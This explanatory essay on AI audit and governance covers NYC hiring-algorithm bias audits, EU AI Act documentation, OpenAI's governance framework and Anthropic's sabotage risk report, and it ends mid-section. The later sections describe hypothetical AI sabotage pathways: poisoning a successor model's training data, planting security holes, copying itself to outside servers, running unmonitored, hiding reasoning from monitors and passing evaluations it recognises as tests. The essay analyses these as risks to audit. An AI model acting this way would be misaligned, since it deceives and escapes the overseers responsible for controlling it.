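An inspector of the intensive-care monitor could start from the hazard of a missed emergency and ask to see its mitigations, along with the current version's test results and release approval. This would reveal a missing test or an out-of-date result. To find a hazard that the maker had never listed, the inspector would need to start from another source, such as complaints from hospitals. The FDA's 2024 guidance suggests that makers explain how they will track adverse events for each update. If they do, an inspector can check whether a new kind of failure appeared after retraining and whether anyone added it to the file.

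## New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and applied since July 2023, covers employers who use machine learning systems to choose between job applicants. Once a year, an outside auditor must compare how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. This is much less than the FDA can ask of a medical device maker, whose whole risk management file is open to inspection. The law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and researchers have studied the results closely.

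### What employers have to do

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines such a tool partly by its technology and partly by how the employer uses it. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a manager's. The law therefore does not apply to an employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight, even if another employer needs an audit to use the same software.

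A covered employer may use the tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, although the employer does not have to offer one. The companies that build and sell most of these tools have no duties under the law.

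### Calculating an impact ratio

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio. If 100 men and 80 women apply for a job and the tool selects 40 of the men and 24 of the women for interview, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30. The women's impact ratio is then 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

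Under US regulators' rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact and a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of the city's worked examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". An employer could post that figure and keep using the tool under this law, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

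Small numbers make the ratio unstable. If the tool in the invented example had selected two more women, their ratio would have been 0.81. Even if the tool treated men and women identically, a gap at least as wide as the original would appear by chance about 16% of the time.

A larger sample would solve that problem, but it would leave other questions open:

| Question | Why the ratio does not answer it | Evidence that would help |
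|---|---|---|
| Is the tool accurate? | A tool that picked people at random would have ratios close to 1 | A comparison with experts' ratings of the same applications |
| Does a high score predict good work? | The auditor counts only who applied and who advanced | The later performance of people with high and low scores |
| Does the result still hold? | The audit lasts a year, even if the vendor retrains the model the next day | A new test for each version |
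| Does the tool harm other groups? | The required categories are sex, race and ethnicity, so age and disability are left out | Tests that cover those groups |
| Why do the rates differ? | Many different causes can produce a ratio of 0.75 | An examination of the model's inputs and training data |

The audit is also not based on a hazard analysis. A safety engineer might start with the hazard that the tool marks down qualified people who took time off work to care for children, then look for the cause, write a requirement, change the model and test it again. An auditor under Local Law 144 only performs the test. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 could drop an input, retrain the model, lower the cut-off or abandon the tool, but the law does not require any of these and the audit provides no basis for choosing among them.

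An auditor could investigate further, but the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

### Why silence is not a breach

In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings, asked the employers to correct any errors, and reported the results in *Null Compliance* (2024). Among the 391 employers, the search found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) had posted a notice.

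These figures do not show that most employers broke the law. An employer that posted nothing might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might have emailed its notices to applicants, in which case the students would not have seen them because they did not apply. It might also have been hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders lack the information to tell whether an employer's silence is a breach. Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but the researchers could not check this.

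The compliance rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many of the 267 employers the law covered. The 14 posted audits would mean 70% compliance if it covered 20 employers, but only 7% if it covered 200. A different sample would have the same problem. This sample was also limited because it consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates.

Only nine of the 386 posted impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers may have withheld worse ones. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

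Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a posted ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a far more expensive discrimination case. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot prove employers are making this calculation.

### The Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review calling the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,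 NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was advised to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Their firm, DCI, sells these bias audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement.

The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

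The gap between one and 17 is good evidence that the department's checks were superficial, even if some of the 17 turn out not to be breaches. But the list of 32 came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that identified companies with posted audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that posted none.

In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is not very reassuring, because it received few complaints and a lack of complaints is hard to interpret. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer reviews of posted audits, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints are so rare, to fully investigate all the potential breaches the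 Comptroller had found, or to create a process for finding breaches without complaints. Such a process would have been the most direct way to reach employers that post nothing.

The department may become more active. Its commissioner since early 2026, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study and a report on how these tools affect employees, but none of these steps changes what the auditor has to calculate.

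### Cheap, comparable and hard to fudge

There is a reasonable case for keeping the calculation simple. A narrow audit should be cheap, a common formula should make results comparable, and a fixed measure should leave little room for manipulation. The best evidence on these points comes from Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), who analysed all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, in 44 reports, for *Auditing the Audits*.

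The calculation is easy, since it needs only a table of applicants, their categories and their results. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their auditing firm built to automate the required tests, though they ran into problems with data and metrics. Using the published audits is much harder. The city keeps no public register, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the reports and extracting their figures. Some employers or auditors had overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

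The results are also less comparable than the audits' shared formula would suggest. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Auditors had disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing that rate. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job, and in 86% they could not identify when the employer first used the tool. Without a version number, they often could not tell whether a change in results between 2023 and 2024 came from a new model or from different applicants.

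The two studies' results are closer than they appear. About 2% of the ratios in the Cornell study were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. But a full audit has up to 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of them). If each had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. The 53% figure also shows that fear of lawsuits has not stopped every employer from posting an unfavourable number.

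The formula is hard to manipulate, but an auditor can change the result by choosing which data to use. The auditor may pool data from several employers, which can hide differences between jobs. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for another. The lower ratio is 0.60 for each job, but when the data are pooled, the tool selects 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) recommends calculating ratios for each position and notes that the city's own worked example appears to merge all the data.

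For tools that give scores, comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median can miss a similar problem. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.25.

Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In some cases, they had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the test provided no information about the hiring tool.

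Missing information is more common. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose 20 more people had applied in the first example without stating their sex. If they were all women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 24% (24 of 100) to 44% (44 of 100), compared with 40% for men, so the tool might heavily favour men or slightly favour women. When Gerchick and colleagues applied similarly extreme assumptions to the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure was 28%. The second assumption is more realistic, but it still leaves a lot of doubt about audits that appear to show no problem.

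The fixed formula helped outsiders find these faults, because a ratio of 1.2 is clearly wrong, whereas a vague assurance that a tool is fair would be harder to challenge. Wright and colleagues also argue that the law's most useful effect may be to make employers measure their results and reconsider whether they need these tools. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York.

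Several changes would improve the audit while keeping it narrow. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register, a standard format, version numbers, and measures based on the cut-offs employers actually use. Wright and colleagues recommend applying the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. This last change would do the most to resolve null compliance, because an employer could no longer avoid the audit by describing its hiring process differently.

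In Illinois, by contrast, using AI in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 if the effect is discriminatory, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). This gives an Illinois employer with an impact ratio of 0.75 a legal reason to find out why, which Local Law 144 does not.

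## The technical file required by the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*) will require much more from the maker of a hiring tool than an annual ratio. It classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and acting as a safety component in a regulated product such as a medical device. The maker of a high-risk system must identify its risks, reduce them and keep a technical file that shows how it did so.

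No maker has to keep this file yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on sale by the date that applies to it can generally stay on sale without a file until its maker significantly changes the design. The omnibus does not specify whether retraining counts as such a change, which is an important omission for learned systems.

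Makers will find these rules harder to avoid than employers find New York's Local Law 144. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal briefing, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. An exam board could not avoid the rules by having a teacher confirm each mark. Under Local Law 144, an employer can avoid the requirements by giving an interview as much weight as the tool's score.

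### A hazard in an exam-marking system

An invented example shows what the file would contain. A company sells software that marks history essays out of 40, using a model trained on 60,000 essays that examiners had already marked. Poor spelling and weak arguments often occurred together in those essays, so the model learned to treat misspelling as a sign of a weak argument, although history examiners are told to ignore spelling. The hazard is that the system gives dyslexic candidates lower marks than an examiner would, and some of them could lose a university place as a result.

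Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires the company to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them, and adopt measures against them. The company must consider people under 18 and other vulnerable groups, so it should think about dyslexia. It must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible before it relies on other controls, or on instructions and training for users. The remaining risk from each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the total remaining risk.

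The company adds spelling mistakes to copies of its training essays, gives each copy the same mark as the original and retrains the model. It also tells exam boards to have an examiner re-mark any essay within two marks of a grade boundary.

Article 9 requires tests against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" the maker has set beforehand. The company decides that, on average, the system may mark dyslexic candidates no more than 0.5 marks below the examiners. On 400 essays by dyslexic candidates, the original model averaged 2.1 marks too low and the retrained model averages 0.4 too low, so the retrained model passes. But if the gap between the system's mark and the examiner's has a standard deviation of 4 marks, the average has a standard error of 4/√400, or 0.2 marks, and the true shortfall could plausibly be as high as 0.8. If the average shortfall were still 0.4, the company would need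 about 4,300 essays to be 95% confident that the true shortfall is within its limit. The Act does not specify how confident a maker must be, or how it should justify a limit of 0.5.

The test also needs sensitive data, because a record that somebody is dyslexic is health data. Article 4a, added by the omnibus, lets makers use such data to find and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The company could argue that essays with artificial mistakes are good enough for training but not for the final test, since dyslexia can affect more than spelling. It must not share the data with other parties, and it must delete them when it has corrected the bias or when their retention period ends, whichever comes first. These protections for the candidates are sensible, but they make the evidence harder to audit. An outside auditor may be able to see only the results, and the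 company may have to collect new essays when it retrains the model.

### Where the hazard appears in the file

Article 11 requires the company to write its technical documentation before it sells the system, and then to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The dyslexia hazard could appear in at least six places:

- the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people whose work the system will mark
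- the origin of the training essays and how the company selected and labelled them
- the test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- the system's accuracy for particular groups and its foreseeable unintended outcomes
- the description of the risk management system
- the plan for monitoring the system after sale

The Act expressly requires some links between entries and leaves others to the maker. Annex IV does not require these entries to share a reference number, so an inspector could find a test of 400 essays in one part of the file and a discussion of dyslexia in another, with nothing to show that they belong together.

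| Link | What the Act requires | What it leaves to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| From a risk to a mitigation | Measures that address the identified risks | Which measures to choose |
| From a hazard to a decision to accept it | An acceptable remaining risk for each hazard and for the whole system | What counts as acceptable |
| From a mitigation to a test | Tests against limits set beforehand | Whether each mitigation has its own test |
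| From a test back to a hazard | No express requirement | Whether to record the link at all |
| From a test to a model version | A record of the system's version and of relevant changes | Whether each test report names the version |
| From a hazard to an owner | A general statement of who is responsible for what | Whether each hazard has a named owner |
| From experience in use to the risk analysis | A review of risks using data from monitoring | Which events should prompt a change |

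A company could include everything Annex IV requires and still be unable to calculate its forward or backward coverage. A careful company would avoid this by putting the same hazard number in every relevant part of the file. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, is stricter because it requires traceability for each hazard.

The omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission will design. This could save a lot of work, but it could also weaken the file if the form requires too little detail about each hazard. That detail matters even for small companies, because a small company can sell a system that marks millions of essays.

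### What the logs have to contain

The technical file shows how the company built and tested its system. Under Article 12, the system must also record events automatically while people use it. These logs should help the company spot situations that could create a risk, monitor the system after sale and notice substantial modifications. The Act lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems that identify people at a distance, so the exam company has to decide what to record.

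A log of only essays and marks would not reveal the hazard, because it would not show which candidates are dyslexic. The company could also record the model version, the number of spelling mistakes and any change an examiner made to the mark. If examiners keep raising the marks of badly spelled essays, the problem has probably returned. The exam board could check more directly by matching the log with its records of candidates who received extra time, if data protection law allows it.

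The maker must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and the technical documentation for ten years. Six months may be too short for exams, because the maker would need logs at least a year old to compare one summer's results with the next.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a much fuller record, a single chronological log of the model's whole life that includes approvals, exceptions to the rules and the reasons for both. The paper describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was running, with which instructions and settings, who had approved it and whether anyone had made an emergency change. At many organisations, this information is scattered across emails, configuration files and several software tools.

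One common way to make the record tamper-evident is to include in each entry a hash of the previous entry, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. An auditor can then detect changes to old entries, but not events that nobody recorded.

The records required by Article 12 cover only what happens while the system operates. An approval or a waived test would normally appear in the company's management records. An investigator has to combine the two sets of records, which is easy if both contain the exact model version and the time, and may be impossible otherwise.

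Developers also tend not to log the measures that would expose a hazard like this one. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 public projects that showed some concern for responsible AI. Of 5,733 uses of specialised responsible-AI libraries, 89.3% concerned privacy and only 2.1% concerned fairness. The developers logged ordinary measures of performance, but not measures of fairness between groups, such as the shortfall of 0.4 marks. Other public projects may do even worse, because the researchers chose ones that had shown some interest in these issues. Companies selling high-risk systems may keep better records, though, since they will have a legal duty to document their tests. The researchers also surveyed developers about what to log, but only 22 (0.8%) of those approached replied,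 so the code is much better evidence than the survey.

### Quality management and the unfinished standards

Article 17 requires the maker to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for work such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting. The system must also state who is responsible for each. At the exam company, one procedure should require staff to repeat the dyslexia test after each retraining and to stop the release if the shortfall exceeds 0.5 marks. Without it, the test result in the file could describe a model the company no longer sells.

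Quality management is the only part of the high-risk rules with a finished European standard. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Authorities presume that a maker who follows a harmonised standard complies with the legal requirements it covers. A company can have excellent testing procedures and still fail to test for dyslexia, so CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), exaggerates when it says that the standard "changes everything".

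Some companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The standard covers topics similar to those in Article 17, so work done for the certificate should be useful under that article. But it is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so the certificate creates no presumption that the company complies. Europe has also chosen to write its own standard on risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that the European committee declined to develop it jointly with the international bodies because of the "specificities of the European context".

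That standard is still a draft. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), dates from May. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November 2026 as the end of the German consultation on it. To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that they could publish overdue AI standards without a final vote if the consultation went well. In that case, they will leave the comments they receive for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A serious gap found during consultation might therefore remain in the first edition.

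The draft requires makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, so the exam company would still have to defend its 0.5 marks. The draft takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971 and has a section on the completeness of risk control. If the final version also adopts the medical standard's rule on tracing each hazard, it would fill several of the gaps in the table, at least for companies that choose to follow it.

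### When an outsider checks the file

Article 43 determines who checks the file before a system goes on sale. For exam marking, as for most uses in Annex III, the maker checks the file itself. It compares its quality management system with Article 17, examines its technical documentation and confirms that it developed the system as described. It then signs a declaration that the system complies.

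Biometric systems are currently the only systems listed in Annex III that can require an outside check before sale. The check is carried out by a notified body, an organisation, often a private testing company, that a government has authorised to do this. If the maker has fully applied harmonised standards, it may check the system itself instead.

AI in a regulated product is assessed under the rules for that product, so a notified body that examines a medical device would also examine its AI. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. Under the omnibus, a manufacturer with high-risk AI in its product may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system itself, such as risk management, data and logging. EN 18286 covers none of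 these, because it addresses Article 17, which is in a different part of the Act. These manufacturers therefore can't assess their own products until more standards or specifications appear.

National authorities can demand the exam company's file later, for example after complaints from dyslexic candidates, and might then find the hazard by asking for results that the company never calculated. Until then, the same people who missed the hazard may be the ones checking for it. The Act does not require companies to publish the technical file, so the public could not go through the test results as readers can with SMIRK's.

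A substantial modification requires a new check. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first check do not count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's change control plan, except that the exam company approves its own plan.

### The separate rules for general-purpose models

If the exam company built its software on another company's language model, the amended Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the supplier will provide. This agreement is important for traceability because the dyslexia hazard could come from training that the exam company did not carry out.

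The language model itself comes under separate rules for general-purpose models. These have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks that could cause serious harm across the EU. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that describes how to do this.

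Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, each developer should write a general framework and then apply it to each model. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they are not. It records the results and its reasons for releasing the model in a Model Report for the Commission's AI Office. The Code lists four risks that every developer must assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Developers should also look for other systemic risks.

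A Model Report is closer to a safety case than to the Annex IV file, because the developer must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer can use the Code to show how it meets its legal duties, but following the Code creates no presumption of compliance. Only following a harmonised standard can create that presumption, and European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

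### What OpenAI's mapping adds

OpenAI responded to these rules on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes its practices under headings that largely match the Code's and also serves as the framework that California requires. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) explains that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and that the new document applies relevant parts of it to particular legal duties. Much of the new document therefore reorganizes existing practices.

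The level of detail differs considerably between the four risks.

| Risk | Levels of capability | How OpenAI assesses the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three tiers | Estimates severity and probability, using measurable thresholds |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three tiers | Estimates severity and probability, giving priority to biological threats; still developing its analysis of nuclear and radiological ones |
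| Loss of control | Three tiers, exploratory except for AI that improves itself | Estimates severity and probability |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers | Is at an early stage of developing a method, and expects to rely on measures such as monitoring after release |

For manipulation, a reader can trace a named risk to a general kind of mitigation, but no further. The framework includes no threshold that would stop a release and no test of whether monitoring works. OpenAI holds that measures such as monitoring after release address many of these risks better than testing before release. That is plausible, but OpenAI could also set a pass mark for monitoring. For instance, it could run mock influence campaigns and publish the share that its monitors detect.

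The mapping adds some useful commitments. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. Such a record would be useful in any hazard log because it shows auditors what to check later. If a model is acceptable only while a filter blocks nearly all requests for help with pathogens, for example, an auditor can check the filter's block rate a year later.

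Responsibility is also clearer, because the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI will review the whole framework at least once a year. For its most capable models, it will decide every six months whether to update the Model Report. It can skip the update if, among other exceptions, it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This avoids duplicated work when the new model is released on time, but if the release is delayed, people may be using the old model with an outdated report.

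Other parts of the framework commit OpenAI to little. OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts, which may include independent testing. The framework describes kinds of safeguards but does not link each one to a hazard and a result. Those links would have to appear in the Model Reports.

### Risks with a heading and risks without one

The best argument for such templates is that a heading makes somebody answer a question. OpenAI's handling of manipulation risk supports this. In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, the risk researcher Andrew Maynard compares successive safety documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy, with a scale from low to critical. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025, saying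 that it did not suit a framework for preventing specified severe harms. Much the same risk returned in May 2026 under the name "harmful manipulation". Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown, and attributes the return to regulators, who had begun to influence the list.

The timing and OpenAI's stated purpose make this explanation convincing. After dropping the heading, OpenAI still planned to address persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. But outsiders lost the published scale and the record of changes, so they had less to hold the company to. The restored heading gives them a named risk and a responsible company, but still no scale.

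Maynard calls a risk that drops out this way an "orphan risk". He argues that companies tend to keep a risk in their own frameworks if it is severe, easy to measure and easy to audit, and if they can manage it without losing much competitive advantage. These criteria also help explain the differences in the table. For example, a developer can test a model's ability to find software flaws far more easily than its gradual effect on what voters believe.

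The EU's templates contain headings for risks specific to machine-learning systems. The omnibus lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack among the risks that the high-risk rules address. The exam company would have a good chance of finding its hazard when it filled in the Annex IV item on accuracy for particular groups. But it could also report results for boys and girls and for each region, never consider dyslexia, and still have an answer under every heading.

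Loss of control is an even clearer example of a risk missing from older safety templates. A model in OpenAI's second tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Because the risk is listed, the company looks for this ability, but the test results are less reliable because a model that has the ability might pass a test meant to rule it out. An auditor would therefore want evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as tests of whether the monitors catch sabotage planted by researchers.

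A list of headings can also make other risks easier to ignore. The Code asks developers to look beyond its four named risks, but OpenAI's framework covers the same four. This may be a sound judgement, but a reader cannot tell which other risks OpenAI considered or why it left them out. A list of rejected risks, with reasons, would be short and useful. The UK Ministry of Defence already expects something similar when a team closes an entry in a hazard log.

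The exam system could also create an orphan risk. If teachers learn what kind of essay the software marks highly, they may train pupils to write it, and those pupils may get less practice in making their own arguments. The system's marks could still agree with the examiners' without disadvantaging any group, so the system would pass every test in the file. The harm also fits poorly under health, safety or fundamental rights. Maynard proposes treating risk as a threat to something people value, which would at least get this problem discussed. The exam board would still need to put somebody in charge of it, because the software company has little reason to volunteer.

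## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviews

Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice send their Model Reports to a regulator. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes risk reports, in which it sets out its arguments for how much risk its models pose. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed three of these arguments with access to nonpublic evidence.

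### Nine pathways and three claims

In its first risk report, a pilot published in October 2025, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means that the model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. A model with goals its developer did not intend is called misaligned. The report did not cover harm that people deliberately cause with a model's help.

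No rule required *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which describes itself as practice for obligations that Anthropic's own policy might later create. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025).

The report's hazards are nine "pathways", which are events that would not be catastrophes themselves but could lead to one. For each pathway, Anthropic estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex its actions would have to be. It then rated each mitigating factor as weak, moderate or strong. Two factors apply to every pathway:

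| Pathway | Misbehaviour required | Lack of harmful goals | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Doing poor work throughout safety research | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
| 2. Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| 3. Planting security holes for later models to use | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| 4. Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderately frequent and complex | Strong | Moderate |
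| 5. Leaking the developer's secrets | Rare, simple | Moderate | Weak |
| 6. Copying itself to outside computers and running there | Rare, complex | Moderate | Strong |
| 7. Running unmonitored on Anthropic's computers | Moderately frequent, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| 8. Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| 9. Skewing decisions in major governments | Frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |

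Three general claims about Opus 4 support these ratings:

1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

Claims 1 and 2 offer the most protection where sabotage would be complex, because Opus 4 would probably make a visible mistake. Claim 3 matters most where the model would have to misbehave often, because only a lasting goal would keep it misbehaving. A leak needs neither complexity nor repetition, and Anthropic found it the hardest pathway to rule out. In a small test of 11 scenarios, each run 10 times, Opus 4 came across apparent evidence of severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company and leaked nothing. If the 110 runs were independent,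 this would support a leak rate below about 2.7%, but repeated runs of one scenario tend to have the same outcome. Anthropic expected a leak to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways.

Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It gave no probability because it did not think anyone understood the pathways well enough to agree on one. It argued that the same evidence would largely cover any severe form of sabotage missing from its list, which it did not claim was complete. This is a sensible way to approach unlisted hazards, though it is hard to test.

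The most useful part of the pilot for an auditor may be a table of circumstances that would undermine each important claim. For example, the argument would need another look if a new model's reasoning improved by at least three months' worth of progress, or if fewer than 25 technical staff could see what a model was doing in a relevant setting. Nearly any newly fine-tuned model needs its own tests before wide use, though small patches are exempt. Anthropic also tied its evidence to particular model versions, deciding that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not the later Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

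### From poisoned data to evidence

In the fourth pathway, Opus 4 tampers with the training data of a later model, a hazard that older machinery does not have. Developers use models to write and edit this data, so Opus 4 could slip in examples that give its successor a harmful goal, which the successor might pursue only in circumstances Opus 4 had chosen. To succeed, Opus 4 would have to plant enough examples to change the successor while keeping each one subtle and the total amount of suspicious data small.

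Anthropic gives three reasons to think this unlikely:

| Mitigating factor | Rating | Evidence | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 has no lasting goal that would make it do this | Strong | Claim 3, based largely on tests of the model's behaviour | Whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests |
| Anthropic checks its training data | Moderate | Automatic filters on much of the data and regular manual spot checks | What share of poisoned examples the checks would catch |
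| Later safeguards would also have to miss the damage | Weak | Expected progress in auditing models and examining their internal workings | Whether this progress will come in time |

The first factor gets a high rating because the model would need to produce far more poisoned data than fits in one interaction. A single lapse would be enough only if the model also did something like planting malicious instructions in a widely used internal tool.

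Claim 2 supports the argument indirectly. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and secretly complete a harmful one. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. A model this bad at hiding what it is doing would probably be detected in Anthropic's other tests and monitoring too. However, Anthropic was not confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability, and it acknowledged that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning.

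The weakest link is between the data checks and evidence that they work. The "moderate" rating is a judgement, and Anthropic redacted some details of the filters, so a public reader cannot trace the rating to a result. Anthropic could strengthen the link by planting, say, 200 poisoned examples in a batch of training data and reporting how many its staff and filters found.

### Scoring the argument claim by claim

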